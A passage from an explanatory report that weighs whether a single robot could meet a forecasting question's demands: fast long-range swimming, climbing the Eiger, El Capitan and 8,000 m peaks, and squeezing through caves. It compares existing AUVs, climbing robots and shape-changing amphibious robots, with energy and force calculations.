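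Autosub is the clearest counterexample. In May 2022, Phillips and colleagues launched an Autosub from Plymouth and sent it to the edge of the continental shelf and back, about 2,000 km in five weeks. No ship accompanied it, although pilots on shore sent it new instructions by satellite when it surfaced. It used half of its 95 kWh of energy, drawing less than 60 watts on average.

Autosub achieved this by going slowly, averaging about 0.66 m/s. It would need 6.8 kW to match Barnett's speed, given its drag coefficient and the 40% propulsion efficiency that Phillips and colleagues estimate. That is 40 times the rating of its 170-watt motor. Over 12 hours, it would use about 82 kWh to cover 193 km, far more energy than it used to cover 2,000 km.

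Autosub's non-rechargeable lithium cells store 684 Wh/kg, more than two and a half times the working figure for lithium-ion. With cells like these, the streamlined robot in the table would need 17 kg of battery. However, such cells usually release energy slowly, so they would probably not suit a 12-hour sprint.

Kongsberg's HUGIN Endurance comes closer to the required combination. The company gives its top speed as 8 knots, its depth rating as 6,000 m and its endurance as 15 days or 2,200 km. Covering 2,200 km in 15 days means averaging only 3.3 knots, so the vehicle cannot keep up its top speed for that long. If its power use rises with the cube of speed, it could run at 8 knots for about a day and would need about 28% more power to reach 8.7 knots. The vehicle weighs 8 tonnes, according to Tringham in *Kongsberg's Hugin Endurance AUV starts sea trials*.

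The German company Euroatlas claims its Greyshark has enough speed and endurance to meet Barnett's target. Covert Shores' *Greyshark AUV* lists a battery version, Bravo, with a range of 60 nautical miles at 10 knots, or six hours. At 8.7 knots, Bravo could run for about nine hours and cover 147 km, still short of the target. The larger Foxtrot version runs on a hydrogen fuel cell and has a listed range of 1,100 nautical miles at 10 knots. That would take about four and a half days, nine times as long as Barnett asks.

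Foxtrot has yet to show this at sea. It began its first tests in the water in April 2026, according to *UDT 2026* (Barton, 2026). Euroatlas told Barton that it could run for six days at 10 knots, which would take it 1,440 nautical miles, not 1,100. The company also said it could run for 16 weeks or 8,000 nautical miles at 4 knots, but covering that distance at 4 knots would take only about 12 weeks. Even the lowest of these estimates implies an endurance far longer than 12 hours.

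The depth rating is also uncertain. Janes (2025) reported a depth rating of 650 m for the 6.5 m-long Greyshark and described 4,000 m as a long-term goal. A year later, Euroatlas told Barton that Foxtrot could operate at 4,000 m. If that is right, a single vehicle could soon combine the speed, duration and depth that Barnett wants.

| Vehicle | Body width | Depth rating | Top speed | Endurance | Source |
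|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrus | 0.48 m at most | 300 or 1,000 m | 2 knots | 2 hours | Advanced Navigation |
| Autosub Long Range 1500 | 0.8 m, plus wings | 1,500 m | 1.7 knots | Five weeks on half its energy | Phillips and colleagues |
| HUGIN 3000 | 0.75 m | 3,000 m | 6 knots | 27–32 hours at 3 knots | Kongsberg |
| HUGIN Endurance | 1.2 m | 6,000 m | 8 knots | 15 days at about 3.3 knots | Kongsberg |
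| Greyshark Bravo | 1.75 m | 650 m | Over 12 knots | 6 hours at 10 knots | Covert Shores; Janes |
| Greyshark Foxtrot | 1.8 m | 4,000 m (claimed) | Over 12 knots | 4.6–6 days at 10 knots (claimed) | Covert Shores; Barton |
| Barnett's robot | Must pass gaps under 0.9 m | 1,500 m | At least 8.7 knots | 12 hours at 8.7 knots | Manifold |

Small AUVs can also be fast. The REMUS M3V, described in JPT's *Micro AUV*, reaches 10 knots and dives to 300 m. JPT does not give the vehicle's endurance, but a small battery would probably not last long at that speed.

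### Can propulsion reach 85% efficiency?

Barnett's 85% figure is easy to reach if it applies only to the motor, since good electric motors already exceed it. But a marine propeller typically converts only 70 to 80% of its shaft power into useful thrust power, and a gearbox loses a little more. With a 90% efficient motor, a 95% efficient gearbox and an 80% efficient propeller, the overall efficiency is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80, or 68%. Reaching 85% with the same motor and gearbox would require a propeller that is over 99% efficient.

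Autosub's 40% is an estimate of efficiency across the whole chain, from electrical power to thrust. Phillips and colleagues compared the electrical power used in trials in Portland Harbour with the thrust power implied by an assumed drag coefficient. If the real drag was higher than they assumed, the efficiency was higher too. They also report that the 6,000 m version fell well short of its planned range, partly because its propulsion was less efficient than predicted.

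Even a perfect propeller wastes some energy, because it pushes the robot forward by pushing water backward, and the moving water carries energy away. A standard formula gives the upper limit:

ideal efficiency = 2 / (1 + √(1 + C_T))

Here C_T is the thrust divided by ½ρv² and by the area the propeller sweeps. If that area equals the robot's frontal area, C_T equals the drag coefficient. The limit is then 97% for the streamlined body and 83% for the body with limbs. Friction on the blades and swirl in the wake lower both figures. A larger propeller would raise the limit by accelerating more water to a lower speed, but it would be harder to fit through a reef.

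A robot could also swim with flapping fins. In a towing tank in the 1990s, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology measured efficiencies as high as 87% for a flapping foil, a rigid fin that swings and twists like a fish's tail. That figure excludes losses in a robot's motor and joints. Complete robot fish are also much slower than Barnett requires. Tunabot, a 25 cm research robot modelled on a tuna, swims at about 1 m/s, less than a quarter of the required speed.

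To test a propeller alone, engineers can measure its thrust, shaft torque and rate of rotation in a tank. Its efficiency is the thrust times the forward speed, divided by the shaft power. To test the whole chain, they can tow the robot without its propeller to measure the drag, multiply the drag by the speed, and divide the result by the battery power the robot uses at that speed. This method is imprecise because a running propeller changes the flow around the hull. Measuring efficiency is even harder for a robot fish, whose moving body produces both the thrust and the drag. If Barnett means the efficiency of the whole chain, this may be the hardest ocean requirement.

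### Working out a position underwater

Satellite signals do not penetrate seawater either, so an AUV usually estimates its position by adding up its movements from its last known position, a form of odometry called dead reckoning. With inertial sensors alone, a constant acceleration error of 0.001 m/s², about a ten-thousandth of gravity, would make the estimate wrong by 180 m after ten minutes.

A Doppler velocity log measures a robot's speed directly. It sends pulses of sound towards the seabed in several beams and measures how much the robot's motion changes the pitch of the echoes. Hydrus uses sound at 2 MHz, so moving along one of the beams at 1 m/s shifts the pitch of the echo by about 2,700 Hz. The robot combines the measurements from the beams to work out its speed and direction.

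This works only close to the seabed, within 10 m for Hydrus, although logs that use lower frequencies reach further. In mid-water, the robot can measure its speed only relative to the water, so it does not detect a current that carries it along. A half-knot current would push it 11 km off course in 12 hours.

Advanced Navigation gives the dead-reckoning error near the seabed as 1% of the distance travelled, which would be 1.9 km over a 193 km swim. Kongsberg claims that its best system can keep the error below 0.01%, or 19 m over the same distance, depending on the equipment and conditions. Barnett does not say how accurate the robot must be, so either error might be small enough in the open ocean.

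Acoustic positioning stops the error from growing. A ship or fixed station exchanges sound signals with the robot and uses their travel time to calculate its distance. It also finds the robot's direction by comparing when a signal arrives at several closely spaced receivers. This method locates Hydrus to within 1.5 m at a range of 100 m and 5 m at 300 m. It works up to 1,000 m away, so a ship would have to follow the robot for the whole 193 km.

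Without a ship, the robot can surface for a satellite fix, but that would interrupt a sustained swim. It can also find its position by matching the shape of the seabed to a stored map. Phillips and colleagues consider this promising for long-range vehicles because it needs no outside help, but they say no single method works everywhere.

Murky water hardly affects inertial sensors or sonar, so Barnett's requirement of 48 hours of autonomous work in low visibility should be one of the easier ocean requirements to meet. The HUGIN 6000 already has the battery life for it.

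### Currents, waves, caves and reefs

A robot that can swim at 8.7 knots can make headway against Barnett's 4-knot current. Its streamlined body would need only about 100 watts to hold its place while facing the current. Autosub, with a top cruising speed of 1.7 knots, would drift backwards. A current from the side is much worse because it strikes the whole length of the robot. On a body 2.5 m long and 36 cm wide, the force could reach 1,000 to 2,000 N, at least six times the thrust the robot needs for its fast swim.

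The robot can avoid most of the force of 9.1 m waves by diving. At a depth of half a wavelength, wave motion is about 4% as strong as at the surface, so for waves 200 m long the robot would need to go down about 100 m. Launch and recovery are riskier, and Kongsberg warns that recovering an AUV in heavy seas can be hazardous. Barnett's upper temperature limit of 45 °C is also too hot for some current equipment, such as Hydrus, which can work in water between −5 and 35 °C.

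In underwater caves, the 152 m depth is a minor problem, since the pressure is only about 1.5 MPa. Navigation is harder because rock blocks acoustic signals from a ship and the robot cannot surface. Sunfish has already mapped flooded caves, and BBC Science Focus' *To boldly go* shows another diving robot, UX-1A, being tested in a Budapest cave in 2019. AUVs face similar problems under ice. An earlier Autosub explored beneath Antarctica's Pine Island Glacier in 2009. According to Nortek's *Navigation for long range AUVs*, newer Autosubs carry a second Doppler log that tracks the ice overhead when the seabed is out of range. A cave robot could track the cave roof in the same way.

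The fastest vehicles would have trouble in reefs because of their size. HUGIN Endurance and both Greysharks are wider than the 0.9 m gaps Barnett specifies. HUGIN 3000 is narrow enough, but it is 5.4 m long and has a top speed of 6 knots. Vehicles of this shape also steer mainly with fins, which work poorly at the low speeds needed in a reef because too little water flows over them. Kongsberg added small thrusters to HUGIN Endurance for manoeuvring below 1 knot.

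Hydrus is small and has seven thrusters, so it can hover and turn in place. With its narrower side across a 0.9 m gap, it would have only about 32 cm of clearance on each side. Its path can stray up to 0.5 m from the planned line, even with acoustic help from 50 m away, so it still needs to sense the coral as it goes.

The 36 cm body from the energy calculation would have 27 cm of clearance on each side and could carry enough battery for the 12-hour swim. It is therefore physically possible for one robot to meet Barnett's demands for speed, endurance and a slim body, at least if it is built only to swim. None of the vehicles in the table combines all three.

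## How close are robots to climbing the hardest mountains?

Besides swimming through coral reefs and the open ocean, the robot would have to climb the Eiger. Reports of robots climbing mountains usually describe one of three abilities. The most common is walking up a path or steps, which some robots now do faster than most people. The second is crossing steep snow and loose rock, which is harder because the ground can slide or collapse underfoot. The third is technical climbing, on slopes too steep to stand on, which takes hands or grippers, ropes, ice axes and anchors. Barnett asks for all three, but most of his conditions concern technical climbing.

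### Walking up a path

*Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that ANYmal, a four-legged robot, walked a 2.2 km loop on the Etzel, a mountain in Switzerland. The route climbs 120 m over wet rock and tree roots, with slopes of up to 38% (about 21 degrees). ANYmal reached the summit in 31 minutes, four minutes faster than the hiking time on the signpost. It finished the loop in 78 minutes without falling, though people had to reattach one of its shoes and swap its batteries.

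The team trained the walking software in simulation, in two stages. First, a "teacher" program learned by trial and error, using exact data about the simulated ground. A "student" program then learned to copy the teacher from the patchy, noisy measurements a real robot would have. In some training runs, the noise made the terrain map useless, so the student learned to use the map when it was reliable and otherwise to fall back on measurements from its own joints. In one test, ANYmal stepped on a foam block that its sensors had registered as solid ground, and the software corrected its estimate of the ground's height once the foot sank. Snow causes the same error, because the sensors detect its surface but the legs sink through it.

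This software takes a speed and direction and computes how to move each leg, but it doesn't choose the route. CERBERUS used it in the Subterranean Challenge, alongside separate software for exploration. Its weakness at cliff edges is especially dangerous on a mountain. The sensors can't detect what lies below the edge, so the software treats the ground as continuing, and Miki and colleagues warn that the robot might step off and fall.

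Newer software lets robots cross rougher ground. In *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026), a single program guides a four-legged robot over gaps, stepping stones, hurdles and fallen branches, using only its onboard sensors and computer.

A race in China has since tested walking robots on a much longer climb. On 2 November 2026, nearly 90 teams brought robots to Mount Taishan, which has uneven, centuries-old stone steps. The main course was 3.9 km long, with more than 3,100 steps and about 600 m of elevation gain, according to Global Times' *Robots tackle Mount Taishan in climbing competition, showcasing powerful capabilities* (2026). A four-legged robot from a subsidiary of the Chinese manufacturer Unitree won the speed race in 43 minutes and 41 seconds.

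People usually take one and a half to two hours, so the winner was 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast. That is slightly below the factor of three that Barnett requires, and the route was steps rather than a hard mountain. Another company, UNIUBI AI, told Global Times that its robot Cyvet had covered the route autonomously in under 36 minutes during testing. That would be 2.5 to 3.4 times as fast as people, but the time is the company's own figure.

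Humanoids did worse, even though the organisers gave them a shorter course. The fastest finished it in 27 minutes and 26 seconds. An experimental version of the Unitree G1 overheated, and its team had to carry it off the mountain on a stretcher, according to *Четвероногий Unitree A2 поднялся на гору Тайшань за 43 минуты* (2026). CBS News' *Robots strut their stuff, race up sacred China mountain* describes another that collapsed on the cobbles and one that fell down a flight of stairs. Still, humanoids have improved quickly. As recently as February 2025, the developers of Tien Kung, a Chinese humanoid, could claim a world first for climbing 134 outdoor stairs, according to People's Daily Online's *China-made humanoid robot 'Tien Kung' completes 134-step outdoor stair challenge* (2025).

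The overheating is a bad sign for longer climbs. An electric motor needs current to support a load even when it isn't turning, and the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current. On steps, the leg motors lift the whole robot thousands of times with little chance to cool. When motors overheated at Taishan, the electronics cut power to them and some robots veered off course. The cold at 8,000 m would help, but the air there is less than half as dense as at sea level, so it carries away less heat than sea-level air at the same temperature.

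Some of the robots also relied heavily on human operators, according to Global Times' *On Mount Tai, a tough test for China's robots* (2026). The finishing times don't distinguish robots that found their own way from those that people steered, so they are better evidence about legs and motors than about autonomy.

### Steep snow and loose ground

On a slope, gravity pulls a robot downhill, and friction has to hold its feet in place. How well two surfaces grip is measured by the friction coefficient, which is the largest friction force divided by the force pressing them together. For a foot resting flat on a slope, it must satisfy:

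friction coefficient ≥ tan(slope angle)

ANYmal's steepest slope on the Etzel required a friction coefficient of 0.38. A 30-degree slope requires 0.58, and a 50-degree slope requires 1.19. Rubber on ice often has a coefficient below 0.2, which is why mountaineers wear crampons, metal spikes that bite into the surface. On loose rock, the foot may grip a stone well, but the stone itself can slide.

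On Chimborazo in June 2026, the humanoid robot Pemba walked by itself only on slopes below 30 degrees. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Робот покорил шеститысячник* (2026) reports that people carried it across the hardest ice and rock. The ascent took about 16 hours, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *De casaco e botas, robô humanoide se prepara para missão no Everest*. Pemba is a modified Unitree G1, about 1.3 m tall, with a thermal jacket and feet altered for snow and ice.

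The expedition was mainly a test of how motors, batteries, cameras and lidar would work at high altitude. The team says Pemba withstood the cold, strong wind and thin air, which is useful evidence for Barnett's environmental conditions. The expedition is weaker evidence about climbing, because the team took over where walking was no longer enough.

### The plan for Everest

Pemba's team, a US-registered non-profit called Geologic Dome, wants to take the robot to Everest next with a Nepali expedition company. Porters would carry it up in parts and reassemble it at camps between 5,364 m and about 7,920 m. In the proposed tests, described by Prasain (2026) in *के रोबोटले सगरमाथा आरोहण गर्ला?*, the robot would run under supervision for 20 to 40 minutes at each stop, within 100 to 200 m of a base station. It would also try to collect litter, with each hand able to carry 2 to 3 kg.

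Even if the plan succeeded completely, it would not meet most of Barnett's high-altitude requirements. The highest camp is about 80 m below his 8,000 m threshold, and 40 minutes is far short of the 14 days he specifies. The robot would not climb between the camps. The team says a summit attempt would come later, after a major upgrade to the robot.

Cold is one reason for the upgrade. Pemba's batteries can lose capacity below about −20 °C, according to Vanguardia's *¿Un robot en el Everest?*, and Barnett's climbing question covers temperatures down to −40 °C. The team plans to heat the battery compartments and use non-freezing lubricants like those used in spacecraft. Both are known engineering solutions, but heating uses energy for as long as the robot stays on the mountain.

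Permission is a more immediate obstacle. Nepal has no law covering non-human climbers, so its Department of Tourism did not authorise the robot for the spring 2026 season. The government asked for draft rules on operating procedures, safety and permit fees. The project was on hold as of summer 2026. The organisers had hoped to begin tests that autumn or winter, but Folha de Pernambuco reports that they are unlikely to receive permission before April 2027.

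Gazeta.ru's *В Непале могут запустить на Эверест китайского робота-гуманоида* (2026) reports that Nepal's National Assembly passed a bill in February that would require human climbers to have climbed a Himalayan peak of about 7,000 m before attempting Everest. If the same rule applied to robots, climbing Chimborazo would not qualify one for Everest.

None of this is likely to decide a question that runs until 2040, because legislators have years to write the rules and Barnett also accepts K2, on the border of Pakistan and China. Waiting for permission could still delay a developer by several climbing seasons, since most Everest expeditions take place in a short period each spring.

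### How much energy does the height take?

Lifting a robot up Everest, like lifting one up a cave shaft, takes little energy. The summit is 3,485 m above base camp. Raising a 35 kg robot that far takes 35 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 3,485 m, or about 1.2 million joules (0.33 kWh). At 250 Wh/kg, a 1.3 kg lithium-ion battery stores that much. Even if only a tenth of the battery's energy went into lifting, 13 kg of battery would be enough.

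Gaining height is therefore not the obstacle, and drones already lift a good deal of cargo on Everest. TRT Global's *Startup Nepal gunakan drone untuk bersihkan sampah di Gunung Everest* describes a test in which a drone delivered 15 kg at more than 6,000 m. The Kathmandu Post's *On Everest, drones are saving lives, not ‘stealing’ jobs* (2026) reports that drones now carry oxygen cylinders and supplies up the mountain and bring waste down. A robot that climbs slowly needs more energy for heating, computing and staying upright than for the ascent, and this energy use grows with every day it spends at altitude.

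A climbing robot can use far more power holding on to a rock wall than lifting its own weight. SCALER, a four-limbed robot of about 10 kg from the University of California, Los Angeles, drew between 50 and 220 watts in its climbing tests. It climbed a vertical wall at 0.35 m a minute, and lifting its weight at that speed takes only about 0.6 watts. Nearly all the power went into squeezing the holds, pushing with the limbs, overcoming motor losses and running the electronics.

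### Why rock climbing is hard

A walking robot can often correct a bad step with the next one. On a vertical wall, a robot has to judge each hold before putting weight on it and keep the forces on all its grips within safe limits at every move.

Take a 35 kg robot hanging from four grips. Its weight is about 343 newtons (N), so each grip carries 86 N if they share the load equally. When one limb reaches for the next hold, the other three must carry 114 N each. The robot's centre of mass also sits some distance out from the wall, so its weight tends to tip it backwards. To prevent this, the upper grips have to pull the robot towards the rock while the lower ones push against it:

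pull on the upper grips = weight × distance from the wall / height between upper and lower grips

If the robot's centre of mass is 20 cm from the wall and its grips are 80 cm apart, the upper grips together must pull with about 86 N, in addition to supporting their share of the weight. A bulky battery on the robot's back would increase both forces.

Each grip is also much stronger in some directions than in others. Many climbing robots grip with arrays of small metal spines, which catch on tiny bumps and pits in the rock. *MOBIUS* (2025) tested a two-legged robot's spined gripper on a grooved aluminium bar, where it held 124 N across the groove but only 24 N along it. Engineers call the boundary between safe and unsafe combinations of force a limit surface.

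In *Co-design of trajectory and morphology for a vertical jump-climbing robot* (2026), engineers measured a gripper's limits by hanging weights from it. In the stronger of two positions, the gripper stayed attached only while a force along the wall kept its spines hooked. The engineers turned the measurements into two inequalities that the software must satisfy when it plans a jump. The limit is harder to predict on rock, because the next patch has different bumps and may be weaker.

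A robot can sometimes make a poor hold usable by shifting its body. Tanaka, Shirai and colleagues (2023) tested this with their climbing robot, SCALER, on a thick, slippery plate that its fingers could not clamp. They calculated that SCALER needed to pull sideways with at least 15.8 N to stop its gripper from sliding. Without this pull, the gripper slid off within 20 seconds. When the pull reached about 20 N, the grip stabilised and SCALER climbed past the plate. Human climbers call this technique a sidepull. However, SCALER was following movements that people had worked out in advance.

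A climbing robot also has to judge its holds. SCALER's team had earlier mapped climbing holds with a camera, accurate to about 4 mm, but left the mapping out of these experiments, partly because the robot's limbs could block the view. *3D Mapping Using a Lightweight and Low-Power Monocular Camera* (2025) describes a camera inside the gripper, which might solve this. Software maps the surface as the gripper approaches and picks a bump the gripper can grasp. The gripper then closes on it, and the software checks the force against a threshold. This worked in a physical test with one limb, not a complete robot. The threshold was also set for the Moon, where everything weighs a sixth of what it does on Earth, so a loose block could pass the check and still break away under the robot's full weight on Earth.

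Small failure rates add up over a long route. El Capitan is about 900 m high, so a robot that gained 30 cm with each new grip would need 3,000 of them. To have an even chance of completing them all, it would need a failure rate of no more than about one in 4,300. In five trials on a vertical wall, SCALER completed 12 of 16 steps, a failure rate of one in four.

This comparison assumes that every failed grip ends the climb and that failures are independent. But the other limbs may hold when one slips, and a rope can stop a fall. A rope would therefore let a robot climb with a much higher rate of failed grips, though the robot would have to place sound anchors, manage the rope and get back onto the rock after a fall.

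### The record on walls and rock

Climbing robots vary enormously in speed, mostly because some surfaces are much easier to hold. Tanaka and colleagues compiled the figures below.

| Robot | Surface | Gravity in the test | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEMUR 3 | Rough, continuous surface | Mars, Moon or zero | 0.0027 m/min |
| HubRobo | Separate holds | Mars | 0.17 m/min |
| SCALER | Vertical wall with moulded holds | Earth | 0.35 m/min |
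| SCALER | Metal bars at 45 degrees | Earth | 4.6 m/min |
| RiSE | Rough, continuous wall | Earth | 15 m/min |
| MARVEL | Painted steel | Earth | 42 m/min |

MARVEL is fast because its magnetic feet stick wherever it puts them. RiSE's spines catch almost anywhere on rough concrete. A robot climbing on separate holds has to place each gripper accurately and wait for it to close, and the two robots that did this were far slower. SCALER reached its top speed on a 45-degree slope, using faster, air-driven grippers on a regular surface.

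LEMUR 3, built by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, makes a different compromise. Its motors turn 1,200 times for each turn of a joint, which gives them great holding strength but makes the robot extremely slow. In 2019, engineers took it to a cliff in Death Valley, California, where it chose its own route. But Tanaka and colleagues say neither LEMUR 3 nor HubRobo can climb freely under Earth's gravity, so the cliff test is better evidence of route-finding than of climbing at full weight.

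SCALER can climb under Earth's gravity, including on overhangs and upside down. But its vertical wall test covered only 35 cm, on plastic climbing-gym holds, and only one of the five trials succeeded from start to finish. In most experiments, equipment on the ground supplied the robot's power and computing. It also climbed without a tether, but on a 45-degree slope.

Newer robots have more abilities but have not yet combined them on natural rock. MOBIUS can walk, crawl and roll, and it has climbed a children's slide and a ladder. On the ladder, it replayed a fixed sequence of movements without correcting its position. *A High-Payload Wall-Climbing Robot Using Passive Bistable Suction Cups* (2026) describes a robot that climbed a steel door, a painted wall and a window. A person placed it on the surface, and a slack cable was attached in case it fell. Suction works well on smooth surfaces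 like these, but on rough rock, air leaks in around the edges of the cups.

### The Eiger, El Capitan and 8,000 metres

El Capitan may be the most approachable of Barnett's three kinds of climb. Its granite is mostly solid, the weather is often good, and developers could practise on short sections close to a road. At SCALER's speed on the vertical wall, the 900 m would take 43 hours without stops, close to the 40 hours of climbing in the earlier example of a typical party. A robot three times as fast as that party would need to climb at about 1.1 m a minute, about three times SCALER's speed. If a robot could climb a whole wall at the speed SCALER kept up for 35 cm, speed on rock would be a smaller problem than reliability.

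Supplying enough energy would be awkward but manageable. At SCALER's power consumption, the 43-hour climb would use between 2.1 and 9.4 kWh, which would require at least 8.6 kg of battery, but SCALER can carry only 3.4 kg up a vertical wall. It could haul batteries up behind it on a rope, as climbers haul water, or rest with its power off, since its spines kept it attached to a wall without power.

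The north face of the Eiger is about 1,800 m high and combines problems that engineers have mostly studied separately. A robot would have to switch between rock and ice, sometimes within a few moves, while stones fall from above. Spines that catch on dry rock may slip when a film of ice covers it, so the robot would probably need ice axes and crampons and the skill to use them on bare rock. None of the climbing robots described above does this, and none places its own anchors or belays. Robots are closer to being able to brace between opposing surfaces, since one called SiLVIA already climbs between two walls.

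An 8,000 m peak can be technically easier. On Everest's usual routes, teams of Sherpas fix ropes in advance, and most climbers pull themselves up with clamps that slide only one way. Barnett does not say whether a robot may use ropes that people have placed. If so, it could climb steep snow without the balance and judgment of an unaided climber, although it would still have to cross crevasses and clip past each anchor. The robot would have to show elsewhere that it can place its own anchors.

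Robots have some advantages over people on all three climbs. They need no oxygen, food or sleep, and can wait out a storm for days if their batteries stay warm. They can also try repeatedly, and Barnett asks for only one successful ascent of each kind. If each attempt on El Capitan had an independent 5% chance of success, twenty attempts would give a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. In May 2026, traders on Manifold put the chance of meeting all the climbing question's conditions by 2040 at 69%. That estimate is hard to justify from the climbing record alone, so it must rest mostly on expected progress.

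Repeated attempts would be cheapest on El Capitan, where a rope could save the robot after a fall and the team could start again within days, and much more expensive in the Himalaya. Vanguardia reports that Pemba is worth about $80,000 and that its founder expects the Everest expedition to cost $200,000 to $500,000, even though porters would carry the robot between camps.

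## Can one machine meet all three sets of requirements?

Walking and tracked robots have the best record in caves, while the fastest long-range swimmers are smooth tubes with propellers. The most capable rock-climbing robot, SCALER, grips with spined fingers. Epoch AI describes a similar division among robots already in use, with wheels for flat surfaces, four legs for rough ground, drones for the air and submersibles for water. Engineers build specialists because a feature that helps in one environment often hinders in another.

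### Where the requirements conflict

Weight causes the worst conflict. A robot can hover in water without thrust only if it weighs as much as the water it displaces, so a roomy hull has to be heavy. The streamlined swimmer that could keep up Barnett's speed for 12 hours would weigh up to 256 kg. If it hung from four grips on a rock face, each grip would carry about 630 N, compared with 86 N for a 35 kg climber. The spined gripper on the climbing robot MOBIUS held 124 N in its stronger direction. A shell that floods in the sea and drains on land would remove much of the weight on land, but the battery alone would still weigh 47 kg.

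Width is a problem too. That swimmer is 36 cm across, but a robot that steers as cautiously as those in the Subterranean Challenge would have to be no more than about 16 cm wide to fit through a 45 cm squeeze. Limbs make the problem worse, because a climber needs them free and a fast swimmer needs them out of the water flow.

Equipment for deep water adds weight that is useless on a mountain. An aluminium housing for the computer and battery, 20 cm across and 40 cm long with rounded ends, would need a wall about 7.5 mm thick to keep the stress in the metal below 200 MPa at a depth of 1,500 m. It would weigh about 6 kg. Motors and gears are also denser than water. A 35 kg robot with a volume of 25 litres would sink unless it carried about 18 litres of deep-sea foam, which would add another 9 kg at 0.5 kg per litre.

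Temperature is also a problem. The oil that protects a joint from pressure in the deep sea thickens in the cold of a high mountain. A sealed housing traps heat, and some robots overheated on the steps of Mount Taishan even without deep-sea protection.

### Comparing energy use

Engineers compare the energy use of different bodies by their cost of transport:

cost of transport = energy used / (weight × distance)

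Cost of transport has no units, because weight here is a force in newtons. A 35 kg robot weighs 343 N, so if it uses 343 joules for every metre it travels, its cost of transport is 1. Lifting the robot straight up takes at least that much energy even with perfect motors, so the cost of transport for a vertical climb can't be below 1. Travel on level ground has no such minimum. In *Locomotion of an Elastic Snake Robot via Natural Dynamics* (2026), some simulated movements have a cost of transport of zero, because the springs return all their energy and the calculation leaves out friction.

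The table gives measured values for two small walking robots, Mugatu and Oncilla. The other values are calculated from the power, weight and speed of machines already described.

| Machine | How it moves | Speed | Cost of transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autosub Long Range 1500 | Propeller | 0.66 m/s | 0.012 |
| Hypothetical 256 kg swimmer, streamlined | Propeller | 4.47 m/s | 0.09 |
| The same swimmer with exposed limbs | Propeller | 4.47 m/s | 0.6 |
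| Oncilla | Four legs | 0.63 m/s | 3.8 |
| Mugatu | Two legs | Varied | 5.3 at best |
| SCALER, on a vertical wall | Grippers | 0.006 m/s | 87–385 |

Swimmers score well partly because the water holds them up, so the fairest comparisons are between machines in the same surroundings. Slow robots score badly because their electronics use power even when they barely move. *The Simplest Walking Robot* (2023) found that Mugatu's power use hardly changed with speed, so it used less energy per metre when it walked faster. *Oncilla robot* (2018) reports a cost of transport of 20.4 at 0.07 m/s, more than five times the figure at 0.63 m/s. Including the 19.6 watts the robot used on standby would raise these figures to about 27 and 4.5.

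The same quantities also set a robot's range:

range = battery's share of total weight × specific energy / (cost of transport × g)

At 250 Wh/kg and a cost of transport of 1, a robot made entirely of battery would travel 92 km. The cave survey could involve 48 km of walking, so the battery would have to make up 52% of the robot's weight, whatever its size. For a 35 kg robot, that is 18 kg. If its computer and sensors drew 50 watts for the full 96 hours, they would need another 19 kg of battery, bringing the total to more than the robot's entire 35 kg. It would have to recharge or walk much more efficiently.

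### One fixed body

A robot whose body never changes can use a separate system for each environment, or use the same limbs everywhere. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) review both kinds in *Design, Locomotion, and Control of Amphibious Robots*. They find that legs work best on rough ground and that propellers are fastest and most efficient in water. But a robot with both has to carry the idle system, and they warn that combining systems can increase size, complexity and the energy needed to move a given weight a given distance.

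One of the robots they describe has tracks and side fins, and reaches 2 m/s on land and 0.51 m/s underwater. Barnett's swimming speed is nearly nine times that underwater speed. Reaching it with the same body and efficiency would take about 670 times the power.

Using the same limbs in two environments saves weight, but they usually suit neither perfectly. *Embodied Design for Enhanced Flipper-Based Locomotion in Complex Terrains* (2024) tested a small robot modelled on sea turtle hatchlings, with different flippers and gaits. Efficient movement required a different flipper stiffness and gait in each environment, so a flipper of fixed stiffness has to be a compromise.

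Salamander-like robots swim by bending their bodies in waves and walk on short legs. One of the best known, Salamandra Robotica II, weighs only 2.5 kg, according to a comparison of such robots in *Multifunctional Locomotion Control of Multi-Jointed BURs with Swimming and gait Capabilities* (2026). Five other robots in the comparison, including the 682 kg CR200, walk or crawl underwater. Water supports most of their weight, so they are weak evidence that a heavy swimming robot could also walk up a mountain.

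Flight would help with cave shafts, and two robots can fly as well as move on land and in water. *Wukong-Omni* (2026) describes a machine that uses the same propulsion unit in all three settings. *TriphiBot* (2026) describes a simpler design with an off-centre weight, but the robot cannot control the direction of its thrust. Its developers also left disturbances from flowing water to later work, whereas Barnett asks for a robot that can resist a 4-knot current.

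A long, thin body would ease the conflict between squeezing and swimming. A body 16 cm wide and 2.5 m long would displace only about 50 kg of water. Even if its drag coefficient were 0.3, twice the earlier value, because it has more surface area relative to its frontal area, it would need only about 19 kg of battery for the 12-hour swim.

A rigid tube of that length would jam at the first sharp bend in a cave, so the robot would need joints, like a snake. Jin and colleagues consider snake-like bodies good at moving through tight, cluttered places but less stable on uneven or slippery ground. Such a robot would also have no hands for placing anchors or swinging an ice axe. A fixed body might therefore satisfy many of the cave and ocean requirements, but it would probably fail in the mountains.

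### A body that changes shape

The best evidence that a robot can avoid this compromise is a 9 kg robotic turtle built at Yale University. *Multi-environment robotic transitions through adaptive morphogenesis* (Baines, Patiballa and colleagues, 2022) describes its four limbs, which change from flippers into legs and back. Copper heaters soften the outer layer of a limb, and a soft artificial muscle underneath then swells or deflates to reshape it, according to Scientific American's *Mighty Morphin' Turtle Robot Goes Amphibious by Shifting Leg Shape*. The layer cools and hardens in the new shape over one to two minutes.

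In *Robotic morphing in the aquatic-to-terrestrial transition*, Baines says the turtle's cost of transport was comparable to that of robots built for a single environment, and in some cases lower. Changing shape therefore does not have to waste energy. But Scientific American describes the turtle as slow and awkward. It also drew its power through a tether, so it did not have to carry a battery big enough for a long journey.

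Other shape-changing limbs are at an earlier stage. *Reprogrammable Phase‐Transition Composites for Adaptive Dynamic Shape Morphing* describes a wheeled robot that moves at 0.38 m/s on land. Its round wheels paddle poorly, so to swim it heats and straightens a strip on one side of each wheel, turns the wheel over and does the same on the other side. *Bioinspired Origami Morphing Limbs for Amphibious Robot Locomotion* uses folding panels that form a cylinder for support on land and open into a paddle. Tests showed that the prototype limb could fold and unfold, but they did not compare its performance with a specialist robot's.

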